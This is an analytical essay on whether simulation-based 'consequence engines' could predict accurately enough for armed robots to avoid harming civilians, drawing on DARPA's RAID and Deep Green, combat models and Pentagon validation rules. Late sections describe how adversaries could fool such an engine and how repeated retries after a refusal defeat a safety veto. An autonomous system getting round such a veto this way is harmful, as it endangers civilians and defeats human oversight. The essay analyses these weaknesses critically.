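With RAID the commander scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. In the second experiment, which had nine of the pairs, the averages were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, and the standard deviation was 10 points. Ownby and Kott give the difference a statistical significance of 81 per cent, below the usual 95. If RAID and the staff had been equally good, RAID would still have won 11 or more of 18 pairs about a quarter of the time. The result is consistent with RAID matching the staff, which was the programme's goal for that phase, but it is weak evidence that RAID was better. A commander at this level would not normally have four experts with him during a battle, so matching them would have been a gain.

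RAID did better at forecasting movement than in the scores. On average, the staff's error in predicting enemy positions was twice RAID's, and in some games RAID placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. The commanders attributed their improvement partly to this accuracy and partly to the timing in RAID's recommended plans. The scores don't show how much each contributed, because the rules required the commanders to follow RAID's general recommendations.

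### How far the 2005 test resembled a battle

Both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit. The enemy could not hide, so feints were the only deception RAID could look for. Even so, RAID recognised only four of the nine feints the enemy players attempted, and the human staff recognised three.

The battle also stopped every 15 minutes so that the commander could receive a new forecast. The battles took place in an Army training simulator, which used probability tables to determine who hit whom. RAID's developers had used the same simulator to learn both sides' tactics. In the corridor experiment, the engine did much better when its simulator also ran the world it was predicting, and RAID had some of the same advantage. However, RAID's test was considerably harder because it faced human opponents, whose decisions nobody had programmed.

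To test whether RAID could detect emotions, the experimenters told certain enemy teams which emotion to act out and had them log how they showed it. In one battle RAID labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly", the commander sent no reinforcements to that flank, and the team never attacked. RAID generally picked out the same teams as the staff did, but 10 to 15 minutes sooner. However, players told to act like cowards have a reason to make it visible, while real fighters may hide their fear or fake it to get a flank left open.

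### When the enemy can hide

Later tests no longer provided perfect information. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report wargames in which each side began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of its opponent's force and learned more only from what its troops and sensors could realistically see. The published comparison covers RAID's estimates of the enemy's current positions, not forecasts of its later positions.

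The researchers drew a circle around every estimated enemy position and enlarged all the circles until they contained half of the real enemy positions. They used the radius at that point as the measure of error. The error was 76 m or less in 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 m or less in 60 per cent of the staff's. It was 50 m or less in 33.9 per cent of RAID's estimates and 9.6 per cent of the staff's.

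This is a clear advantage, but a circle of 76 m radius covers 1.8 hectares, which in a city may include dozens of homes. Kott and Milks concede that the measure reflects only the better half of the estimate, and that requiring the circles to contain 60 per cent of the enemy might change the conclusions significantly. Their definition also does not penalise an estimated position where nobody was hiding, since an extra circle can only help to cover real enemy positions. Such errors matter little to a commander who wants to know which streets to avoid, but they would endanger people living at the wrongly marked address if a weapon used the estimate.

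### Better than the staff, or good enough

Kott and Milks discuss two ways of validating such a system. In the first, engineers show that the error is usually below some acceptable limit:

*P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ*

Here *S* is the true situation, *S′* is the system's estimate, *δ* is the largest acceptable error and *θ* is the lowest acceptable probability of staying within it. In the second, they show that the system usually does better than an accepted standard, such as a group of human experts whose estimate is *S″*:

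*P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ*

They compared the system with a staff that received the same reports, rather than judging it by its error in metres, because that error depends heavily on how well the enemy hides and how good the scouts are. The same system may stay within 50 m against clumsy opponents but be 300 m out against skilful ones. The comparison with a staff largely cancels out these differences.

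Comparing RAID with human staff is a sensible way to judge the software, but it does not show that anyone can rely on its estimates. If an enemy's deception makes the staff's estimate wrong by 500 m and RAID's wrong by 400 m, RAID still passes that test. A consequence engine's predictions must be close enough to the truth for the robot to choose the right action, however badly a human would have guessed.

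Kott and Milks say they did not check RAID against real battles because they found very few cases in which anyone had recorded the enemy's actual situation precisely and reliably enough. Live exercises with real soldiers were an alternative, but they are expensive and give researchers little control over what happens.

In 2007 Stilman Advanced Strategies, the company behind Linguistic Geometry, won a two-year Army contract to connect RAID's technology to the map and messaging system in the Army's vehicles, according to *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2007). During exercises at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, a company commander used the technology from a moving command vehicle to look for likely ambushes and routes of retreat. Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for these trials. A later version, LG-RAID,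 was a lightweight planning tool that the Army considered using to keep small units from being surprised.

### Deep Green and the graph of futures

DARPA's second programme, Deep Green, began in 2008 and was meant for larger units (brigades and battalions). Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often made plans obsolete before anyone could carry them out. In *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, he defines surprise as a point in a battle where a commander has no options left. Deep Green was supposed to make such moments rare by simulating options before and during the fighting.

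The design had three parts. The first would turn a plan that a commander drew and described on a screen into a detailed one. The second, called Blitzkrieg, would simulate the plans of all sides against each other and was meant to produce outcomes that differed in kind. If two forces met, one might collapse quickly, one might withdraw and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might retreat with heavy losses. Ordinary combat models instead run the same battle hundreds or thousands of times and report a distribution of casualties. The third part, Crystal Ball, would compare incoming reports with the simulated outcomes, update how likely each one was, and warn the commander when a bad one was becoming more likely.

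*A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation* (Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, 2008) describes how one contractor, SAIC, built the simulator. The simulator broke a plan into simple tasks, each with a condition for stopping, such as reaching a certain line or coming under fire. Where events could go more than one way, such as at a road junction or on meeting the enemy, it could split the future into two branches and record a probability for each. The resulting graph had loops, because troops may have to clear the same building twice, and dead ends, from which no further task led to the goal.

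The number of futures in such a graph grows quickly. If each side has three options, there are nine pairings. If each pairing reaches five points where the fight could go either way, it has 32 possible futures, which makes 288 in total. DARPA's target for the first phase was to analyse three options per side in under 30 minutes. The target for the last phase was three minutes, or about 0.6 seconds for each of the 288 futures if the computer ran them one after another.

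SAIC's program dealt with this by devoting most of its computing to the likeliest futures. At each branching point, it could ignore the alternatives, stop simulating a line of events, or choose how detailed a model to use for the next stretch. The corridor robot saved time in a similar way by ignoring robots outside its area of attention. Concentrating on likely futures is reasonable for a commander preparing for the probable course of a battle. It is less suitable for avoiding harm to civilians, because an unlikely future in which a shell hits a crowded shelter may matter more than all the likely ones.

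Pratt and colleagues call accurate prediction and timely execution the two hardest issues, and describe an architecture without reporting how accurate its predictions were. SAIC's Deep Green contract was worth more than $42 million if DARPA took up every option, according to SpaceWar's *SAIC Awarded Contract From DARPA To Support Deep Green Program* (2008). DARPA also hired a separate company to test the system and planned two experiments in each phase, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*. There seems to be no published comparison between the futures that Deep Green predicted and what happened next, even in an exercise.

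Only the drawing interface reached soldiers, under the name Sketch-Thru-Plan. In a 2008 evaluation it interpreted spoken and drawn symbols correctly 96 per cent of the time. In 2013, twelve soldiers who knew the Army's existing planning system placed symbols on a map more than twice as fast with Sketch-Thru-Plan. Army and Marine Corps organisations adopted it for planning exercises. These results concern how well the software interpreted a plan, not whether it could predict the plan's outcome.

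### What a combat model contains

Deep Green and RAID both needed a model of what happens when two forces fight. Many combat models descend from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In the best-known version, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

*dx/dt = −by* and *dy/dt = −ax*

where *x* and *y* are the numbers on each side, and *a* and *b* are how fast one fighter on side *x* or side *y* puts enemies out of action. From these it follows that *ax² − by²* stays the same throughout the fight, so the side with the larger starting value of *ax²* or *by²* wins.

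Suppose 100 fighters meet 80, and both sides fight until one has nobody left. The forecast depends on how effective each fighter on the smaller side is compared with one on the larger side:

| Relative effectiveness of the smaller side | Predicted winner | Winner's survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side | 60 |
| 1.3 | Larger side | 41 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 12 |
| 2.0 | Smaller side | 37 |

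The arithmetic is exact, but the forecast is only as accurate as the number in the first column. That number has to combine the effects of training, morale, cover, leadership and surprise, and nobody can determine it from a map before the fight. The predicted winner changes when it rises from 1.5 to 1.6.

Official reviewers complained about this weakness for decades. In 1975 a RAND analyst wrote that the need for empirical work was so great that the Pentagon should move talent out of model building on a large scale, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). A report from around 1980 by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, described the scientific understanding of how effective conventional forces are in war as "relatively primitive". DARPA sponsored *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 RAND paper by Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal on the state of military combat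 modelling.

Part of the difficulty is joining models together. A model of individual soldiers and a model of whole brigades describe the same battle at different levels of detail. According to the US National Academies, making such models agree is conceptually very difficult, and very few military researchers have tried to do it rigorously. A system like SAIC's, which switches between levels of detail, depends on this work. If it simulates a likely attack in detail and an unlikely one coarsely, a difference in predicted casualties may come from the models rather than the attacks. A consequence engine that saved computing time the same way could choose an action just because the model used for it gave more optimistic results.

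Specialists also disagreed about the basic approach. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, complain that the debate over new Pentagon models often came down to sorting people into camps with labels such as "Lanchester" or "attrition". Paul Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, still had to argue for including "soft factors", meaning qualitative influences on a fight, which critics thought made a model less rigorous. But these factors affect the battle even if a model omits them, so omitting them is also a guess. In the Lanchester example, it amounts to setting the first column to 1.0.

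### Checking a model against real battles

Many old battles have records from both sides, which RAID's developers lacked. In the 1990s the Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat statistically, tested its own model, the TNDM, on battalion-sized battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later. The researchers simulated each battle twice, first giving both sides the same "combat effectiveness value", a number for how well a force fights. They used the result to work out which value would have fitted the battle, then ran the model again with that value. They made no other adjustments, to avoid suspicion that they had tuned the model to match the outcomes.

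Only the first run, before the simulation is adjusted to match the records, tests a forecast. With equal ratings for both sides, Lanchester's equations predict that 100 fighters will beat 80. If the records show that the 80 won with 37 men left, the equations give the smaller force a relative effectiveness of about 2.0. A second run with that number will produce 37 survivors because the number was calculated from them. The second run can still be informative about results not used in the adjustment, perhaps the ground gained or the other side's losses. It cannot predict how an army will do next week against an opponent it has not fought before. After several battles between the same forces, an analyst could use the number to predict the next one, but would be assuming that neither side had become better trained, more tired or more frightened in the meantime.

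Military forecasts are harder to test than the robots' predictions in the Bristol arena. Blum's team could compare hundreds of seconds of predicted and real movement in an afternoon. Armies have few battles to learn from, no two battles are alike, and an army's own forecast may change the outcome.

### Advising a commander and choosing an action

A simulation can be useful without being accurate. A training simulator needs an opponent who behaves plausibly enough to make officers think, even if a particular enemy would have acted differently. When planning an operation, a staff can use a doubtful model to find a possible gap in the plan, then judge for themselves whether the gap is real. In Surdu's example, a commander who wants to blow up a bridge knows that nobody will be able to cross it afterwards, but a computer could show him that supplies can't get through either and that people can't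 reach their work. That would be useful even if the model would get the number of casualties badly wrong.

In Deep Green, people devised the options and chose among them. DARPA acknowledged in its solicitation, as quoted by Defense Industry Daily, that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", although it hoped that computers would later contribute some. RAID did recommend moves, and for the 2005 experiment its commanders had to follow them in general terms. But a person turned each recommendation into orders and could depart from it as needed.

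A consequence engine acts on its predictions without a person first checking whether they look absurd. The 2014 robot did this every half second. RAID took minutes to produce a forecast, which is fast enough for a commander who asks for a new one every 15 minutes. A weapon deciding whether to fire at a moving target would have to predict far faster, with less information about the people around the target than RAID had in its first tests.

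No fielded weapon is publicly known to choose its actions with a consequence engine. Arkin's governor, which did part of the same job, was a prototype. The nearest well-known case is Israel's Iron Dome, a defensive system that calculates where an incoming rocket will land and normally doesn't fire an interceptor if the rocket is heading for open ground. It decides by predicting what would happen if it did nothing. But physics largely determines an unguided rocket's path, which makes it easier to predict than people, who can react to being watched or disguise where they are going.

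## How accurate a simulation would have to be for combat

To spare civilians, a consequence engine in an armed robot would have to predict at least six things about each possible attack. The laboratory experiments tested only one of these predictions, in a simple form.

| What the engine would have to predict | Did the laboratory work test it? |
|---|---|
| Where the people in view will be some seconds later | Partly. Most of the "people" were robots with simple programs, and the predictions ran at most 15 s ahead |
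| Who is there but out of sight | No. Overhead cameras tracked every robot |
| Who will arrive before the weapon does | No. Everyone was in the arena from the start |
| How people will react to an attack | No. Proxy humans only stopped or turned aside when a robot came close |
| What the weapon will do to its surroundings | No. The worst outcomes were a slow collision and a fall into a virtual hole |
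| What an opponent will do who knows how the engine works | No. None of the proxy humans tried to mislead the robot |

Zapata's caregiving robot worked without overhead cameras and reasoned about objects that the person walking could not see, but the robot could. A civilian in a cellar is hidden from a combat robot itself, so its simulation leaves her out, even if it runs for longer or in finer detail.

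The researchers did not claim to have covered any of this. Blum's team present the corridor experiment in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* as a case study, not an engineering solution, even for safety around pedestrians. Winfield told Elektor Magazine that the method works if the robot "can sense the world sufficiently well". He said that accurate sensing was still a hard problem and that a practical ethical robot was a long way off.

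### How civilians move under attack

Survivors of real attacks often describe behaviour unlike the panicked rush for the exits in the simulations that the corridor team cited. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher studied accounts of the London bombings of July 2005 for *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009) and found much more mutual help than selfish behaviour. Helping makes people's movements harder to predict, because a person who stops to help a stranger stays in the dangerous place, and one who goes back for a relative moves towards it. A model that extends everyone's present path gets both wrong. However, the accounts are memories of bombs on trains and a bus, and an engineer cannot use them to work out how far people will have moved after ten seconds.

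A simulation can fail to predict the deaths of civilians, even ones who are not moving, if its starting data leaves them out. In March 2017 a US-led coalition aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the US military's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had put in the building, which collapsed and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. The coalition had not known about the civilians or the explosives, so a simulation that began with its information would have predicted two deaths and some damage to the roof.

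In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone crew followed a car for about eight hours because they believed the driver was planning an attack. He was an aid worker, and the missile they fired after he had driven home killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found that the drone's video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, and that the people watching had missed it. A good model of daily life might have helped, since children often come out when a car arrives at a house. But the crew would have had to tell the simulator that the house was a family home, and they believed it was something else.

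### Ten seconds of walking

The figures in the calculations that follow are made up, and none of them describes a real weapon.

A woman is walking along a straight street at 1.5 m/s. An attack would take 10 s to arrive and would endanger everyone within 20 m of where it landed. The robot can aim at point A, 12 m behind her, or point B, 30 m ahead of her. Its engine predicts that she will keep walking and rejects B.

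| What she does | Her position after 10 s | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking, as predicted | 15 m ahead | 27 m | 15 m |
| Stops | Where she started | 12 m | 30 m |
| Turns back | 15 m behind | 3 m | 45 m |
| Starts running at 3 m/s | 30 m ahead | 42 m | 0 m |

If she stops to look in a shop window, the prediction is 15 m off, so A is now the point that would injure her and B is safe. The same 15 m error arises if she turns 60 degrees into a side street at the start. The corridor robot's predictions, by comparison, were off by less than half its safety distance.

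The designer could add a margin. If the engine required everyone to be at least 35 m away in the prediction, the extra 15 m would cover a walker who stopped, though not one who turned back. Both A and B would fail the test, and the robot would hold its fire. However, the area that must be empty would be three times as large. With a delay of 30 s instead of 10, the distance would be 65 m and the area more than ten times the original. Someone is nearly always within 65 m of any point in a town, so the engine would reject almost every shot, and few armies would buy a robot that never fired. Still, holding fire is often the right decision for an armed robot, even though this kind of paralysis was a fault in the corridor.

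### The best-looking of thirty attacks

The second problem is that a robot that picks the attack with the lowest predicted harm tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose it simulates 30 possible attacks, each of which would injure 10 civilians, and its predictions are correct on average but scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the lowest of the 30 predictions is 2.04 standard deviations below the truth, so the robot predicts about 5.9 injuries from an attack that would cause 10. If the limit were 6, that attack would pass, although all 30 should fail.

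James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Comparing more options makes it worse. With two equally good options, the chosen one is overestimated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, rising to 2.04 with 30 options and 3.24 with 1,000. A faster computer that let the robot compare more attacks would therefore make its prediction for the chosen attack less trustworthy, unless its predictions also became more accurate.

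Real attacks would differ from each other, so choosing between them could reduce injuries. Suppose the true number of injuries varies from attack to attack, around an average of 10 and again with a standard deviation of 2. The attack that looks best in simulation is now predicted to cause about 4.2 injuries and would actually cause about 7.1 on average. That is better than picking at random, but it still breaks a limit of 6 that the attack appears to meet comfortably.

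Statisticians deal with this by moving each prediction part of the way back towards the average. In this example the correct amount is half, which turns 4.2 into 7.1 and doesn't change the ranking. Engineers can know the correct amount only if they have already measured how large the errors are. The robot could instead simulate the winner again with new random guesses, which removes the luck but not the mistakes that all the runs share. If the map omits five people in a cellar whom every attack would injure, all 30 predictions and the repeat will be five too low. The robot may still rank the attacks correctly, but it will go wrong when it compares them with the limit or with not attacking.

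### How many clean runs it would take

Suppose engineers tested an armed robot 54 times, as often as Blum's team ran their comparison with real robots, and it never endangered a civilian. If the chance of failure in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. For 54 runs, this is 5 per cent when *p* is about 5.4 per cent. A robot that failed on average in one run out of nineteen would therefore still pass the whole test about once in twenty attempts, so engineers couldn't rule out that failure rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

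To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attacks is 63 per cent.

In a laboratory, 3,000 short runs would take a few weeks, but that many would not be feasible in anything like a battle. Even RAID's simulated battles numbered only 18 pairs. The runs also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. From 3,000 runs down the same street with the same volunteers, testers would learn a lot about that street but little about the next town.

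Simulating 3,000 test runs of 10 s each would take only 50 seconds at the speed of the 2014 robots' simulator. But if the robot's engine and the test use the same simulator, the results leave out the reality gap, as they did in the corridor team's simulated runs.

### Valid for one purpose

The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the situation, so these calculations don't produce a single figure. An error of 15 m, for example, is harmless if everyone is a kilometre away. The US military's general rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), allow for this by judging a model against its intended use. Verification checks that the model matches its developers' description of it. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation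 officially certifies the model for one such use, so a simulation accredited for training officers would need a new certificate before a robot could choose attacks with it. The effort put into these steps should be in proportion to the risk.

The instruction also gives the Defense Intelligence Agency final authority over models of foreign forces, and each armed service final authority over models of its own. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain models. The instruction does not name an authority for models of civilians, which an engine meant to spare civilians would need most.

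A stricter manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations that stand in for live trials when the department tests a weapon. It doesn't cover a simulator that runs inside a robot during a fight, but its requirements would suit one:

- The people who accredit the model decide at the start how much uncertainty they will accept.
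- The engineers list the conditions they will test, because a model may be valid under some conditions and not others.
- They may not validate a model with the data that they used to create, fit or train it.
- They estimate random errors, which shrink as data accumulate, and also systematic ones, which do not.

The NAO experiments, which used home-made proxy humans, would have had trouble meeting the third requirement. The fourth concerns the people in the cellar, whom the simulation leaves out however many times it runs.

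Where live data are missing, the manual allows engineers to extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge, if they quantify the uncertainty. This would work for the path of a falling bomb, but no comparable law predicts how civilians react to an attack, and engineers can't collect live data by shooting at volunteers. The manual does accept data from combat, so recordings of past attacks might provide some of the missing data. But it also warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation altogether, so predictions of how civilians react might never qualify.

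The department has kept revising these rules. The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* updated the Army's policy on validation in May 2025. AFACPO's *Documents Under Review*, an index of acquisition documents, lists a companion manual from December 2024 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

A separate Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for the weapons themselves, and its stated purpose includes minimising the probability and consequences of failures. Garamone (2023), in the Pentagon news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, explains that commanders and operators must still use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An operator who relied on a consequence engine would still have that duty, and she probably could not fulfil it without knowing the conditions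 in which the engine's predictions were accurate.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to that directive within 90 days and a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help, because a model of how an enemy behaves goes out of date quickly, but 90 days is short for working out how to validate such a model. The deadline passed in early September. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a *Washington Post* report, describes the revision as still under way after UN talks in Geneva that month. At those talks the United States and Russia had a requirement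 that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely removed from a draft agreement.

### An opponent who knows the model

An earlier version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, lists spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, along with unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The 2023 text requires autonomous weapons to work as expected against opponents who adapt. None of the three calculations allows for such opponents, because they all treat errors as accidents that happen at some rate.

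If an engine predicts correctly in 990 of 1,000 typical situations, it fails 1 per cent of the time when situations arise by chance. But an opponent who discovers one of the other ten can stage it repeatedly, and the engine will then fail almost every time. A low average error in trials therefore doesn't show that an engine is reliable against an opponent, and neither do 3,000 runs without a failure if nobody in them was trying to cause one.

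Opponents could exploit the engine's caution as well as its mistakes. If they knew the robot held its fire whenever a walker might come within 20 m, they could keep civilians close to them at all times. The law of war forbids this, but it would stop the robot from firing at them. Reducing the 20 m margin in response would put the same civilians in more danger.

The opponent may also want the robot to fire. In a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon about the planned revision, Senator Ruben Gallego argues that if a single incident could make the United States lose the use of foreign bases or airspace, adversaries have a reason to trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). Most work on military deception concerns enemies who try to avoid an attack, but an enemy who wanted dead civilians on film would try to make a crowded building look empty to the engine.

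Secrecy is one partial defence. The Department of Defense's testing manual requires officials to protect validation reports that reveal a weakness an adversary could use, but an opponent can also learn by watching the robot. The engine could also simulate the opponent's best reply to each action, as RAID did. With 30 actions and 30 replies, this would take 900 simulations per decision, thirty times as many as the 2014 robots ran, and would cover only the replies the designers included. RAID had far more time for each forecast and still missed most of the feints. Testers could pay people to try to fool the robot, which would at least reveal the tricks those people think of.

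### Whether a rough simulation beats a person or a rule

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a robot with a poor simulation to one with none. For example, a rule that used a map of where everyone is now, as Arkin's governor did, would choose B because the walker in the street is 12 m from A and 30 m from B. If she kept walking, as people usually do, the attack would reach her. If she keeps walking 80 per cent of the time, stops 10 per cent of the time, and turns back or starts running 5 per cent of the time each, the rule's choice endangers her in 85 per cent of cases and the engine's in 15. Using the rule also amounts to predicting that nobody will move, which is a poor prediction.

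The comparison with people is less clear. Arkin has long argued that a robot, which has no life to lose, could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. In wargames with limited information, RAID estimated enemy positions better than a human staff did. But the Kabul crew had eight hours and faced no one who could shoot at them. They misjudged who the driver was, and a simulation that started from their judgement would have been wrong too.

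Winfield has claimed, including to Elektor Magazine, that a robot with an internal model can cope with situations nobody foresaw. This is true of new arrangements of familiar things, such as three pedestrians and a van in positions no designer thought of, but not of new kinds of things, such as the explosives in the Mosul building. Combat models have a long record of leaving out morale and surprise, which suggests that robots will meet other things their models lack.

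Suppose a simulation includes everything relevant in 98 attacks out of 100, and a person working alone unexpectedly harms civilians in 1 per cent of those. In the other two, the simulation leaves out something relevant, and the person's rate is 30 per cent. The person's overall rate is then about 1.6 per cent. If the simulation cuts the rate in the first group to 0.1 per cent and changes nothing in the second, the overall rate falls to about 0.7 per cent. The simulation has prevented more than half of the harm, although about 86 per cent of the remaining harm comes from attacks where it leaves something out.

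Both positions are compatible with these numbers. Which is right depends on whether people become less careful in the unusual cases once they have a simulation to rely on. If the rate in those cases rose from 30 to 75 per cent, the overall rate would be back at 1.6 per cent, the same as without the simulation. Settling this would take trials of people with and without the simulation, not just measurements of the simulator's accuracy. To have a four in five chance of detecting even the large improvement in this example, experimenters would need about 2,300 attacks in each group.

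### A simulation that may only veto or advise

A simulation can be less accurate if its only role is to block attacks that people propose. Suppose they propose 1,000 attacks, 50 of which would hit civilians they don't know about. An engine that detects 60 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the rest would block 30 of the dangerous attacks and 95 of the others. It misses 40 per cent of the dangerous attacks, so it is nowhere near good enough to choose attacks, but a commander could weigh the benefit of using it as a veto against the loss of the 95 other attacks.

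The veto has to be absolute, and the corridor engine's was not. When it predicted danger, it subtracted a penalty about a hundred times as large as the highest score an action could earn for serving the robot's task. This excluded dangerous actions as long as a safe one remained. If every action was dangerous, all carried the same penalty, and the one that best served the task scored highest. That is tolerable for a robot trying to cross a corridor, but an armed robot with this engine would favour the most useful attack when every attack endangered civilians. "Do not attack" must therefore always be an option, with no penalty.

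Repeated attempts can also defeat a veto. If the engine catches a dangerous attack 60 per cent of the time, and the controller responds to each refusal by proposing a slightly different version, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 92 per cent, assuming the engine's errors are independent. Retrying in this way favours attacks that the engine wrongly predicts to be safe, which is the optimiser's curse again. Arkin's governor does something similar when it searches for an acceptable release point. One remedy is to make each refusal block all attacks on that target for some minutes, whatever the weapon or angle.

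When an engine vetoes an action, the robot's inaction can allow harm, as in the hole scenario. If a robot guarding a shelter refuses to fire at an attacker, the civilians inside may be killed. For that task, an engine would have to accurately predict the harm of both acting and holding back, and compare the two.

A simulation can be less accurate if it only advises a person, because the person can reject a forecast that looks absurd. A forecast that "somebody comes within 20 m in 3 of 20 simulated futures, and the cellar is unknown" shows the person what to check, while "nobody within 20 m" hides the uncertainty. Checking also takes time. In the street example, the person would have to read the forecast, question it and decide while the woman was walking, and if she has stopped, the forecast's error grows by 1.5 m every second. Advice is better suited to decisions that can take hours, such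 as choosing a time of day when a street is usually empty.

On 20 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has published rules, and it is unclear whether a commander would have to confirm every attack or only approve the operation as a whole. If one approval were enough, a consequence engine could choose each attack without anyone looking at its predictions.
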